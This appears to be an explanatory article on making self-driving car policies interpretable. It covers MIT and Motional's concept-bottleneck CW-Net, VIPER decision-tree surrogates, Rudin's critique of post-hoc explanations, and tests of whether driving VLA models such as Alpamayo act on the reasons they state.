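Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional have put this kind of layer into a real car. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) first appeared in a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), and *Nature* published a revised version in September 2026.

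CW-Net starts from a planner that Motional had already trained. The planner gives each of many candidate trajectories a reward score and picks the best. The researchers froze its weights and inserted two parts near the end. The first, a concept classifier, converts the planner's internal numbers into a probability for each named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second, a new reward layer, uses those probabilities to score the candidate trajectories.

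The new pieces are trained to match the concept labels and to keep CW-Net's driving decisions the same as the original planner's. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the published version learned its concepts from 130 million examples of driving scenes, each with several labels. That is far too many to label by hand, so software presumably did most of the labeling.

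The extra layer reduced driving quality very little. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Momchil Tomov, an engineer at Motional and one of the senior researchers, puts the difference in benchmarks at under 1%. The team tested the layer on an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, which was sensible because a planner that seldom surprises anyone would make few decisions that need explaining.

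### The cone, the cyclist and the parked vehicles

On the test track, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The team removed the cone, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data.

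Removing the cone was a physical counterfactual test that ruled out the driver's theory, but it did not by itself confirm the phantom-vehicle explanation. To confirm it, an engineer could set the stopped-vehicle score to zero and check whether the planner's decision changes to driving on, which takes seconds with a bottleneck.

In the second case, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the driver inferred that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the "close to cyclist" score stayed low, and the driver became more careful after noticing this. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate backup braking system had overridden them.

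Accounts of this case differ on how the emergency braking was discovered. MIT News credits CW-Net's explanations. In The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the low score raised a doubt and investigators found the braking system afterwards. The Rundown's account must be closer to what happened, since the backup system is outside the planner and no concept score could have revealed it. The layout guarantees that the scores determine the planner's choice, but not that the car carries out that choice.

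The score was low because the engineers had not set up the experimental planner to take in cyclists, although the car's perception system had detected this one. The classifier reads the planner's internal numbers, so it had no direct information about the cyclist. The low score was therefore useful only to someone who could see the cyclist through the windscreen and notice the mismatch. Someone reading a log of the scores afterwards could not have told whether the planner lacked information about a cyclist or no cyclist was there.

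The preprint's other track case, which concerned parked vehicles, is weaker evidence because of a detail in a footnote. The team used a variant of CW-Net that computes the concepts in parallel with the original reward layer, so the scores on the display did not determine how the car drove. Koh and colleagues excluded this design, along with one other. The scores may have described the planner's internal state correctly, but they were a post-hoc explanation that needs the same checks as any other.

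### What the online studies measured

The preprint also tested the explanations online with 120 people. Without CW-Net's explanation, people tended to accept the wrong mental model of why the car behaved as it did. Their average agreement with it was 5.46, compared with 3.37 when the explanation was available. This large difference fits what happened with the safety driver on the track.

However, the researchers had to drop a fourth case after finding that its explanation was false and something else had caused the braking. Participants had still accepted it because they had no way to check it. The shift from 5.46 to 3.37 therefore shows that the explanations were persuasive, but whether they were also correct depends on the evidence from the track.

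The published version reports different studies, according to The Rundown, the source for all the figures in this paragraph. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other, which had 99 participants after attention checks, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This is a stricter test than comparing an explanation with nothing, because having anything to look at might help. Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events.

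The 99-person study used recordings made on public roads while a person was driving, so CW-Net's scores could not have caused the car's motion. The study provides evidence that named concepts help people anticipate what happens in traffic, which is useful, but little evidence that the explanations are faithful. Neither study shows that CW-Net prevents crashes.

### How faithful the scores are

Eoin Kenny, the lead researcher, told MIT News that the design is "causally faithful" and provides "certain guarantees". Tomov goes further and writes that the final decision stage acts only on the named concepts, so if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. This follows from the layout for the scores in the main design, but it is too broad a claim about the car, because the backup system did the braking in the cyclist case.

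The names are harder to defend. In the preprint, the classifier had low precision, which is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of real cases that it finds, and accuracy is the share of all its answers that are correct. Accuracy can look excellent for a rare concept while precision is poor. Suppose a cyclist is close in 200 of 10,000 scenes. A classifier that finds 180 of them and wrongly reports a cyclist in 490 other scenes has these results:

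| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (180 + 9,310) ÷ 10,000 | 94.9% |
| Recall | 180 ÷ 200 | 90% |
| Precision | 180 ÷ (180 + 490) | 27% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why evaluators should ask for each concept's precision and recall separately. With this classifier, nearly three out of four reports of a nearby cyclist would be false.

The developers' causal argument partly answers this objection. If the classifier detects a stopped vehicle that is not there and the planner brakes because of that score, the score still correctly explains why the car braked. The traffic cone case is an example. Engineers want to find such false alarms because the classifier's errors then cause errors in the car's driving.

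But this argument assumes that a high "stopped vehicle" score represents the same thing in the planner whether or not a vehicle is there. If the score is often high on empty roads, it might be tracking something else, such as a narrow lane or a spot where the recorded drivers usually slowed. The display would look the same whether the planner had falsely detected a vehicle or was slowing for a narrow lane that the score also encodes, but the two problems need different repairs. To tell them apart, an engineer would have to change the lane width and the vehicles one at a time and see how the score responds.

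The second training signal rewards CW-Net for copying the original planner, and its driving performance comes within 1% of the planner's even though its decisions pass through named concepts. The concepts may cover nearly everything that matters to this planner. Alternatively, the probabilities, which the design does not need to round, may carry some of the information the concepts leave out, as the van score carried information about the shadow. The small loss in performance is therefore not evidence against leakage. A simple first test would be to round the probabilities to yes or no and measure how much worse the driving gets.

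CW-Net's task is also easier than it would be in an end-to-end policy, because its planner receives objects that another part of the car has already detected, not raw pixels. In this respect, it is a learned planner inside a modular system. If the perception system mistook a dark shadow for a stopped vehicle, CW-Net would correctly show that the planner braked for a stopped vehicle, but its concepts would not reveal the perception error. A policy that works from camera images would need a classifier that finds the same concepts in much less orderly numbers. According to the team's project page, as reported by The Rundown, CW-Net is a proof of concept tested in a limited set of scenarios with one type of planner, and drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

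### Cost maps and detected objects

Other designs expose intermediate steps that people can read but that don't name the reasons for a decision. In a planner that picks the path with the lowest learned penalty, the decision depends by construction on the map of penalties, or cost map, just as it depends on the scores in a bottleneck. If a car with such a planner braked for a shadow, the map might show a penalty of 9 on the dark patch and 1 beside the van. An engineer could see that the patch was the problem, but not why its penalty was high, since a 9 could equally stand for an oil spill or a pedestrian predicted to step out. However, leaving the penalties unnamed avoids the risk of giving them the wrong name.

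UniAD, an end-to-end driving network presented at CVPR 2023, contains modules that detect and track objects, draw a map, forecast where other road users will go and predict which parts of the road will be occupied. *GraphAD* (2024) explains that researchers added such tasks to end-to-end networks for transparency and safety. After an unexpected stop, an engineer can inspect UniAD's object boxes and forecasts much as they would the log of a modular system.

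The resemblance is partly misleading because UniAD's modules pass on queries, which are lists of learned numbers, rather than the readable outputs. Its planner works from the knowledge that the earlier modules extract, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes. The boxes on the engineer's screen are decoded from some of those numbers, so they may omit the cause of a stop, as Waymo's object list may. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that when such a network performs well, it may be unclear which component is responsible.

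An engineer can test whether the planned path depends on a detected cyclist by deleting the cyclist's query, rerunning the planner, and seeing whether the path changes. Deleting the cyclist's box from the display changes nothing, because the planner never reads it. As a control, the engineer can delete the query of an irrelevant parked car.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a planner can work without these modules. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) replaces them with a simpler description of the surroundings. UniAD took 465.1 milliseconds per plan, 71.8% of it spent on the modules, while the new system took 138.3 milliseconds in total. This doesn't show whether UniAD's own planner relies on the modules, because the new system is a different planner trained without them. But it does give developers a reason to drop the modules,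 since a system that gives up these human-readable outputs can plan about seven times a second instead of twice.

Giving the planner less information doesn't necessarily make it drive worse. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that compressing the description of the scene before it reaches the planner made driving substantially more robust in tests where the policy controlled the car. The compressed description is still a list of unnamed numbers, so it doesn't explain the planner's decisions by itself. But the result suggests that a narrow layer of named concepts may harm driving less than the bird results imply.

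## Replacing or approximating the policy with a small readable one

A layer of named concepts makes a policy only partly readable, because a large network still computes the scores. Developers can go further and train a policy small enough for a person to read. They can use it to replace the original policy or to approximate it, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats these two uses separately.

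Developers can let the small policy drive the car. Its rules are then the reasons for what the car does, but it still has to drive well enough. Or they can leave the original network in control and use the small policy as a surrogate, a simpler model that copies the network's decisions and that people can read instead. A surrogate has to describe the network correctly, whether or not it could drive the car itself. The same training procedure can produce a policy for either use, so it is easy to mistake evidence for one use as evidence for the other.

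### Copying a network into a decision tree

The best-known procedure is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It produces a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the ball to the left of the paddle?" Each answer leads to another question or to an action. The procedure needs a neural policy that already performs well, and then works like this:

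1. Run the neural policy and record each state it meets, with the action it chooses there.
2. Give each state a weight according to how much the worst action would cost.
3. Draw a training set from the records in proportion to the weights, and fit a tree to it.
4. Run the tree, record the states it reaches, and look up what the neural policy would have done in each.
5. Add these to the earlier records and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the best tree.

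The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min over actions of Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward that the neural policy can expect from that state, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first and then carries on as usual. If the policy can expect 20 points and the worst action would leave it with 19, the weight is 1. If the worst action would leave it with 5, the weight is 15, and the state turns up 15 times as often in the training set. A small tree then uses its few questions where mistakes are expensive. For a car, a second in which a pedestrian is about to step out would count for far more than a second on an empty motorway.

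Step 4 is needed because the tree makes its own mistakes, which take it into states that the neural policy never visits. NVIDIA added shifted images to PilotNet's training for much the same reason.

On the Atari game Pong, 80 rounds of this produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the neural policy did. An older method that does not use the weights needed 7,967 nodes to play as well. However, the tree's input was a set of numbers giving the position and motion of the ball and the paddle, rather than the screen image.

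A tree of 769 nodes contains 384 tests. If the tree is well balanced, a single decision uses about nine of them, so an engineer can trace why the paddle moved up at one moment. To know what the tree will do in general, the engineer has to read all 384. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER because people can't work through its deep trees themselves.

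### Proving that the tree never loses

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. A tree divides all possible states into regions and assigns one action to each. In a simplified Pong, where a single paddle keeps a ball in play against a wall, simple formulas describe the ball's motion. Together, the tree and the formulas reduce the game to a list of linear inequalities, which a standard solver can search for a starting position from which the paddle misses.

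The solver only has to check one bounce. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies to every later bounce.

The tree for this game had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in testing, but the solver found a losing position. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that case. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

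The neural policy did not lose from that position, so the copying had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot know whether the neural policy loses from other positions. A proof about the tree is therefore valuable when the tree is in control, but it provides very little assurance when the tree is only a surrogate for the neural policy.

Even when the tree itself is in control, the proof depends on assuming a frictionless ball with a minimum vertical speed. For real Atari Pong, the researchers had no formulas for the game's motion and could not prove that the tree wins. They could only calculate how far the numbers describing a state can change before the tree's action changes, which took under three seconds per state. For a neural policy, an existing tool took 12 to 649 seconds to do the same calculation on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

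A similar proof for a car might show that it brakes for every pedestrian on its list of detected objects, but it could not show that the list includes every pedestrian.

### Short programs and nineteen neurons

A readable policy can also be a short computer program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural policy to drive in a racing simulator, then searched for a program that behaved as much like it as possible. For the search, people must supply a programming language suited to the task and a sketch of the program. The 2020 survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that the programs scored lower than the neural policies but still satisfactorily.

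The program's inputs must also be meaningful. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which applies the idea to scheduling, first converts the raw state into concepts that people understand. It limits programs to a depth of four because deeper ones, though they perform better, are harder to read.

The small policy closest to end-to-end driving is a controller with 19 neurons, which Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) describe in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*. It steers a real car along its lane using 253 connections, few enough to draw on a sheet of paper, and the researchers could follow what each neuron did during a drive. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) later used decision trees to describe individual neurons in such a network, and found one that made finer steering adjustments when the car was to the right of the lane's centre.

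But the 19 neurons receive only 32 numbers, which a convolutional network computes from the camera image. MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* reports that the whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters. Even with several parameters per connection, the readable part can account for only a percent or two of them. The two parts learned together, so the steering error shaped the 32 numbers as well. This makes it hard to accept what one of the developers told MIT CSAIL, that the convolutional part has nothing to do with the steering. If this car swerved for a shadow, an engineer could identify which of the 32 numbers caused it, but would still need a saliency map or a counterfactual test to learn that this number represented a shadow.

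### A one-question surrogate for the shadow-braking car

Suppose an engineer fits the smallest possible decision tree to the shadow-braking car, whose braking is b = 2.7 × min(1, 4s) + 0.3 × v. The tree has a single split, on whether the shadow's darkness s is at least 0.25. It predicts braking of 2.85 metres per second squared if so, and 1.5 otherwise.

Above the split, the car brakes at between 2.7 and 3.0, so the surrogate is never wrong by more than 0.15. Below the split, the car brakes at anything from 0 to almost 3.0, and the surrogate can be wrong by 1.5. This happens, for example, on a clear road with no shadow and no van, where the car doesn't brake at all.

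Researchers usually report a surrogate's fidelity, the share of test states in which it chooses the same action as the policy. For braking, the engineer has to allow some tolerance, say 0.15. If 950 of 1,000 test recordings contain a dark shadow and the other 50 show a clear road, the fidelity is 95%. The average error is at most

(950 × 0.15 + 50 × 1.5) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.22

The surrogate is wrong about every clear road, even though both figures look good. If it controlled the car, it would brake on an empty street and go from 50 km/h to a stop in about nine seconds.

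Adding questions reduces the error, but the tree grows quickly. To keep the error within 0.15 everywhere, it needs at least 36 predictions below the split, because the braking rises steeply there. A tree that ends in formulas instead of fixed numbers needs only two formulas, 10.8s + 0.3v below the split and 2.7 + 0.3v above it, and has no error. The form of the surrogate can matter more than its size, and an engineer who doesn't know the rule has to guess which form will fit.

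Published fidelity scores are often well below 95%. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) copied a neural policy for running a power grid into a decision tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and its choice was among the network's top three in 99.9%. The tree may control the grid nearly as well as the network, but as an explanation of what the network did, it is wrong in more than a fifth of test states.

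Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) found in *ReShap* that fidelity is also a poor guide to how well a copy performs. For one policy that landed a simulated spacecraft, a decision tree matched 78% of the policy's actions but earned 45.6% of its score. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, matched 73% of the actions and earned 198.4% of the score, so it was clearly not behaving like the policy despite matching most of its actions.

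Average fidelity is least informative about rare situations, which are the ones investigators care about. If one test state in 10,000 resembles the moments before an accident, a surrogate can be wrong about all of them and still have a fidelity of 99.99%. An investigator should ask for the surrogate's largest errors and its fidelity in situations like the one under investigation.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

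Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects surrogates altogether and argues that people should make such decisions with models that are readable in the first place. A surrogate that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, so as long as the original is needed, its surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If the surrogate is wrong a tenth of the time and nobody knows when, people cannot trust any of its explanations.

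A surrogate can also match a model's predictions while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race, so COMPAS may have used only those. Similarly, if every test recording of the shadow-braking car shows either a van with a dark shadow or neither, a tree that checks only for the van has perfect fidelity. It could mislead an engineer into thinking that the car brakes for the van.

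Many people accept these risks because they believe readable models are less accurate, an assumption DARPA also illustrated in a chart. Rudin calls it a myth that they always are. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as well in data from Broward County, Florida. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1%, and readable models helped the team find errors in the data.

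Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect this. When many different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. This variety makes it hard to tell what a network responds to, but it also lets developers look for the readable model.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal and puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

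The main objection is that most of this evidence comes from tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. In a camera image, no single pixel means "pedestrian". In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), Weld and Bansal agree that readable models can compete when there are a moderate number of meaningful features, but say they do much worse on images and video.

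Rudin limits the strongest claims to structured data. For images, Rudin offers a different kind of readable model, a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. It classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, because the bird's head and throat look like those of a clay-coloured sparrow in the training pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, but a deep network still determines which parts count as similar.

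Another objection is that a decision tree can be too large to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree had about 1,800 questions when its depth was limited to 15, and about 4,200 when the limit was 20. Few people would find a tree of that size easier to read than a network with a few dozen weights.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is convincing for surrogates meant to stand in for the whole policy, but it goes too far for explanations of single decisions. "Without the shadow, the car would have braked at 0.3" leaves out most of the policy, but it is true, and an engineer can check it by testing the car itself.

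### What readable policies cost in performance

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made the largest recent comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They copied neural policies into about 40,000 smaller ones, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks, and measured readability by how long each policy takes to compute an action and how long it is when written out. These measures only approximate how readable a policy is to a person, but they make it possible to compare a tree with a network.

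Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, where 20 numbers describe the state, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game described by 180. The Atari policies received lists of objects rather than pixels, so the readable ones failed on Seaquest even though they did not have to interpret images. The best type of policy varied by task. A tree gave the best balance of readability and score on Pong, and a small network did on the spacecraft landing task.

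*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) limited its trees to a size of 1,024. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) used data from a Belgian offshore wind farm.

| Task | Source | Readable policy | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated running robot, score | Bastani and colleagues | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Simulated running robot, score | *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* | 5,023 | 8,898 |
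| Spacecraft landing, score | *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* | 233 | 149 |
| Wind farm, cut in imbalance costs | *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* | 82% | 93% |

The two robot results are hard to compare because the neural policies differed, but the tree that came within 5% of its network's performance had 9,757 nodes. The wind-farm difference is larger than it looks, since 18% of the costs remain under the readable policy and 7% under the neural one. But these figures may exaggerate how much performance is lost by using a readable policy, because every readable policy in the table was trained to imitate a neural one. *SPOT* (2025) points out that the best small tree for a task may behave differently from a large network, so a tree trained directly on the task can do better than one trained to imitate the network.

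None of these policies works from images. Qian and colleagues, however, started from the screen in the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. Their trees kept at least 98.9% of the score in Road Runner and almost exactly matched the neural policies in Ms. Pac-Man. These results exclude one set of policies that always took the same action, which any surrogate can copy. The trees are easy to follow but hard to interpret, because a convolutional network first turns the screen into 16 unnamed numbers, and the trees use only those numbers to choose an action. One explanation is that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above 0.81, feature 7 was at most 1.97 and feature 11 was at most 20.08. Nobody can tell from this whether the agent was avoiding a ghost.

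*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a design meant to make a driving network more interpretable also reduced its traffic infractions in the CARLA simulator, with state-of-the-art performance from a single camera. This is good evidence that interpretability need not make driving worse, but the policy is still a deep network that no one could read from end to end. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024), a survey of explanation methods, includes a category for turning an entire network into a more readable model, but lists the studies that have done this as "Not available".

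## Having the policy state its reasons, and checking that they drive the action

Developers can train even a very large network to produce sentences such as "Slowing down because a cyclist is ahead." Almost anyone can read such a sentence, unlike a decision tree with thousands of questions. Stated reasoning is a policy's account, in words, of the situation and of why it acts. It is the easiest kind of explanation to understand, and probably also the easiest to believe without checking.

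### Reasons from people watching the video

A network needs examples to learn to give reasons. For *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) hired people online to watch dashboard-camera videos of about 40 seconds each while imagining that they were driving instructors. The annotators described what the driver did, such as "The car is moving into the left lane", and separately gave the reason, such as "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". The resulting dataset, BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), covers 6,984 videos and more than 26,000 actions.

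None of these reasons came from the drivers. The annotators could also wind the video forwards, so a reason might mention something the driver had not seen yet. More importantly, the explanations describe human drivers, while a network that learns from them has to explain its own driving. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that asking people cannot provide a true account of what a network was doing.

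They built two networks. The first, a controller with an attention layer like Kim and Canny's, turned video into acceleration and changes of course. They then froze the controller and trained the second network to write a description and a reason from the video and the controller's outputs. Some versions of the second network had to use exactly the controller's attention, while others had their own and were penalised for any difference. For comparison, they also trained a version without either constraint. They call its text rationalisation because it justifies the action regardless of which parts of the picture the controller used.

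In one clip, the controller attended to a vehicle in front. The two explanation generators tied to the controller's attention gave that vehicle's slowness as the reason, whereas the untied generator gave the car's right turn. Yet human judges accepted explanations from all three at similar rates. Out of 250 explanations from each, they accepted 165 from the generator penalized for departing from the controller's attention, 160 from the untied one, and 156 from the one that shared the controller's attention exactly. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The judges could see whether a reason fitted the video, but not whether the controller had used it, so their ratings measure plausibility.

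Even text tied to the policy's attention is a post-hoc explanation, because the text had no effect on the driving. A region that receives attention may have no effect on the driving either.

### One sentence, then a path

More recent policies can produce the text before they act. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a network that takes images and text as input and outputs text and actions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are among the most heavily tested VLAs for driving, and *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first of them to give reasons.

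The model receives two seconds of video from two forward-facing cameras, the car's recent motion and sometimes a navigation instruction. A vision-language model uses these to generate a short explanation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next. The model stores intermediate numbers for every image patch and text token.

A smaller network, the action expert, reads this whole store. It starts with random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart. It then adjusts them in five or ten steps until they describe a path the car can drive. Braking therefore appears explicitly in this model's output, as negative acceleration.

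The sentence comes before the path, so it can influence the path. But the action expert also receives numbers that come directly from the images and the car's motion, so the sentence is not guaranteed to affect the path. Some concept networks have a similar side channel that lets them bypass their named scores.

### Training by examples, then by rewards

NVIDIA compiled about 700,000 video segments, each with a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, human annotators watched only the two seconds before the decision and marked possible causes. They then watched what happened next, chose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, and wrote the explanation using only the causes they had marked. This kept them from citing later events as causes, which was possible in BDD-X. Models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the segments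 in a similar way.

The first stage of training adjusts the weights to make the recorded text and path as probable as possible, given the video. The text still describes a human driver's probable reasons for acting. NVIDIA found that a model trained only this way could contradict itself. In one case, its text described stopping at a stop sign and then driving on, but its path stopped halfway and never resumed.

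The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for the same scene, software scores each one, and training makes the outputs that beat the group's average more likely. The score includes a large reasoning model's grade for the text, from 0 to 5, based on how well it matches the reference text. It also includes a simple check that gives 1 if the path does what the text describes and 0 otherwise, and a measure of the path's quality. NVIDIA added these rewards step by step to a small version of the model:

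| Training | Grade for text | Text and path agree | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m |
| With a reward for the text | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m |
| With rewards for text and agreement | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m |
| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m |

In the second row, rewarding the text alone produced much better explanations, but they matched the car's own driving less often, so reading explanations is not enough to judge them. The reward for agreement fixed most of this mismatch, but it covers only the manoeuvre, not the reason for it. For example, "Slow down for the cyclist" passes if the car slows down, even if it does so for something else.

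### The cost of 40 tokens

Text takes time to generate. In the tests that *Alpamayo-R1* reports, each plan took 99 milliseconds, including 70 to generate 40 tokens of text. A version without text took 29 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds.

Some developers therefore use the text only for training. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes research systems such as VERDI and DSDrive that learn from written reasoning but compress or remove it when driving. Other systems generate text that the planner never receives, and Manalu and colleagues report that OmniDrive is one of them.

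There is much less evidence about cars in service. NVIDIA drove Alpamayo-R1 through city streets in a test vehicle, but that doesn't show that any production car displays or stores its reasons. The Waymo slide lists "rationales" among its model's outputs but doesn't show whether the robotaxis generate them during a ride or whether anyone keeps them. An investigator who receives a stated reason from a manufacturer should ask when the software generated it and whether the planning component received it before it planned the path.

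### Useful reasons and true ones

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a policy's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. For example, learning to describe cyclists might help a network detect them, even if the description it writes on a particular street doesn't affect the path it chooses.

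To test whether better text goes with better driving, an annotator compared an Alpamayo model's text for 200 driving scenes before and after the reward stage of its training, judging whether each version fitted the scene. The reward stage often made the model's path more accurate even when the text had stayed much the same or become worse. The path's sideways error fell most reliably where the text had improved, so the two may be connected, but 200 scenes split into several groups are too few to be sure.

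A faithful sentence has to give the real cause of the action, and an engineer who tests only whether the text affects the path can easily miss a false one. Suppose a new version of the shadow-braking car produces a sentence before it brakes. Whenever a dark shadow lies on the road, the sentence is "Slow down because of the parked van." The action part brakes at 3.0 metres per second squared if the sentence begins with "Slow down" and otherwise does not brake. If an engineer replaces the sentence with "Keep speed since the road is clear", the braking falls to 0. The text does drive the action, but the reason it gives is false, because the shadow led the car to produce the sentence. To discover this, the engineer has to erase the shadow from the picture and let the car produce a new sentence.

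A stated reason can also be true without driving the action. Another car might brake using the images alone and correctly report "Slow down because of the dark shadow." Editing that sentence would not change the braking. Text that fails the editing test may therefore still be true, but it is a separate report and needs checking against the policy's behaviour like any other post-hoc explanation.

### Reversing the sentence

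Manalu and colleagues tested whether the text affects the path in four VLAs. They recorded the text and path that a model produced for a scene, then altered the text, fed it back with the same images and random numbers, and measured how far the path moved. In one edit, a language model rewrote the decision so that, for example, "Nudge left" became "Nudge right". In other edits, they inserted a decision from another scene, negated the decision, deleted the text, or replaced it with meaningless filler.

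A path might move slightly after any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. The researchers therefore paraphrased each text as a control and calculated

effect = movement with the edited text − movement with the paraphrase

where movement is the average distance between matching points on the new path and the original one. They also blanked each model's cameras, to compare the effect of the words with the effect of losing sight of the road. The table gives some of the results, with AutoVLA and ORION tested on one dataset and the Alpamayo models on another.

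| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.20 m | 0.45 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION | −0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.005 m | 3.28 m |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than reversing its meaning did. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to all three kinds of changed meaning, and its largest response was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

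Manalu and colleagues regard 19.46% as weak coupling, but the coupling is probably stronger than it sounds. Blanking the cameras removes most of what the model can learn about the road, so even a very influential sentence would fall well short of 100%. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is nearly half a car's length. The new decisions also often contradicted the scene, so a model would score very well on this test by obeying "Keep speed" even if the car would then hit a pedestrian.

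On average, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text moved the path only about as much as paraphrasing it did. False text could change the path, but the meaning of the model's own text seems to have added little to what the action expert could get from the images. A sentence that can change a decision may therefore have made no difference to the decision under investigation. An investigator needs to run the editing test on that particular scene, because averages over hundreds of others can't show whether the text affected that decision.

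### Does the car go the way it announced?

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited text with their paths. In scenes where the text described an upcoming move to the left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 scenes (93%). The rates for Alpamayo-1.5 (71 of 155, or 46%) and Alpamayo-R1 (59 of 121, or 49%) were no better than chance.

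The endpoint is a poor measure for many of Alpamayo's manoeuvres, though. Its driving decisions include the "in-lane nudge", which *Alpamayo-R1* defines as a temporary shift within the lane to leave more room around an obstacle. The planned path lasts 6.4 seconds, so the car may move left around a van and return to the middle of the lane before the path ends.

The shape of the road matters too. At 10 metres per second, the path is 64 metres long. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the lane itself ends

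64² ÷ (2 × 1,000) ≈ 2 metres

to the right of where a straight road would have taken it. A car that announced a nudge to the left, moved half a metre left and stayed there would still end up about 1.5 metres to the right. The test would count that as a contradiction. A fairer measure would be the car's largest sideways distance from the centre of its lane while it passes the obstacle.

The median endpoints of AutoVLA's announced lefts and rights were 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that it was often making proper turns, while Alpamayo-1.5's were 0.01 metres apart. The figure of 71 out of 155 therefore doesn't show that Alpamayo-1.5 contradicts itself half the time. AutoVLA's 93% doesn't show that its text causes its driving either, because the model also receives a driving instruction, which its text and path can each follow independently.

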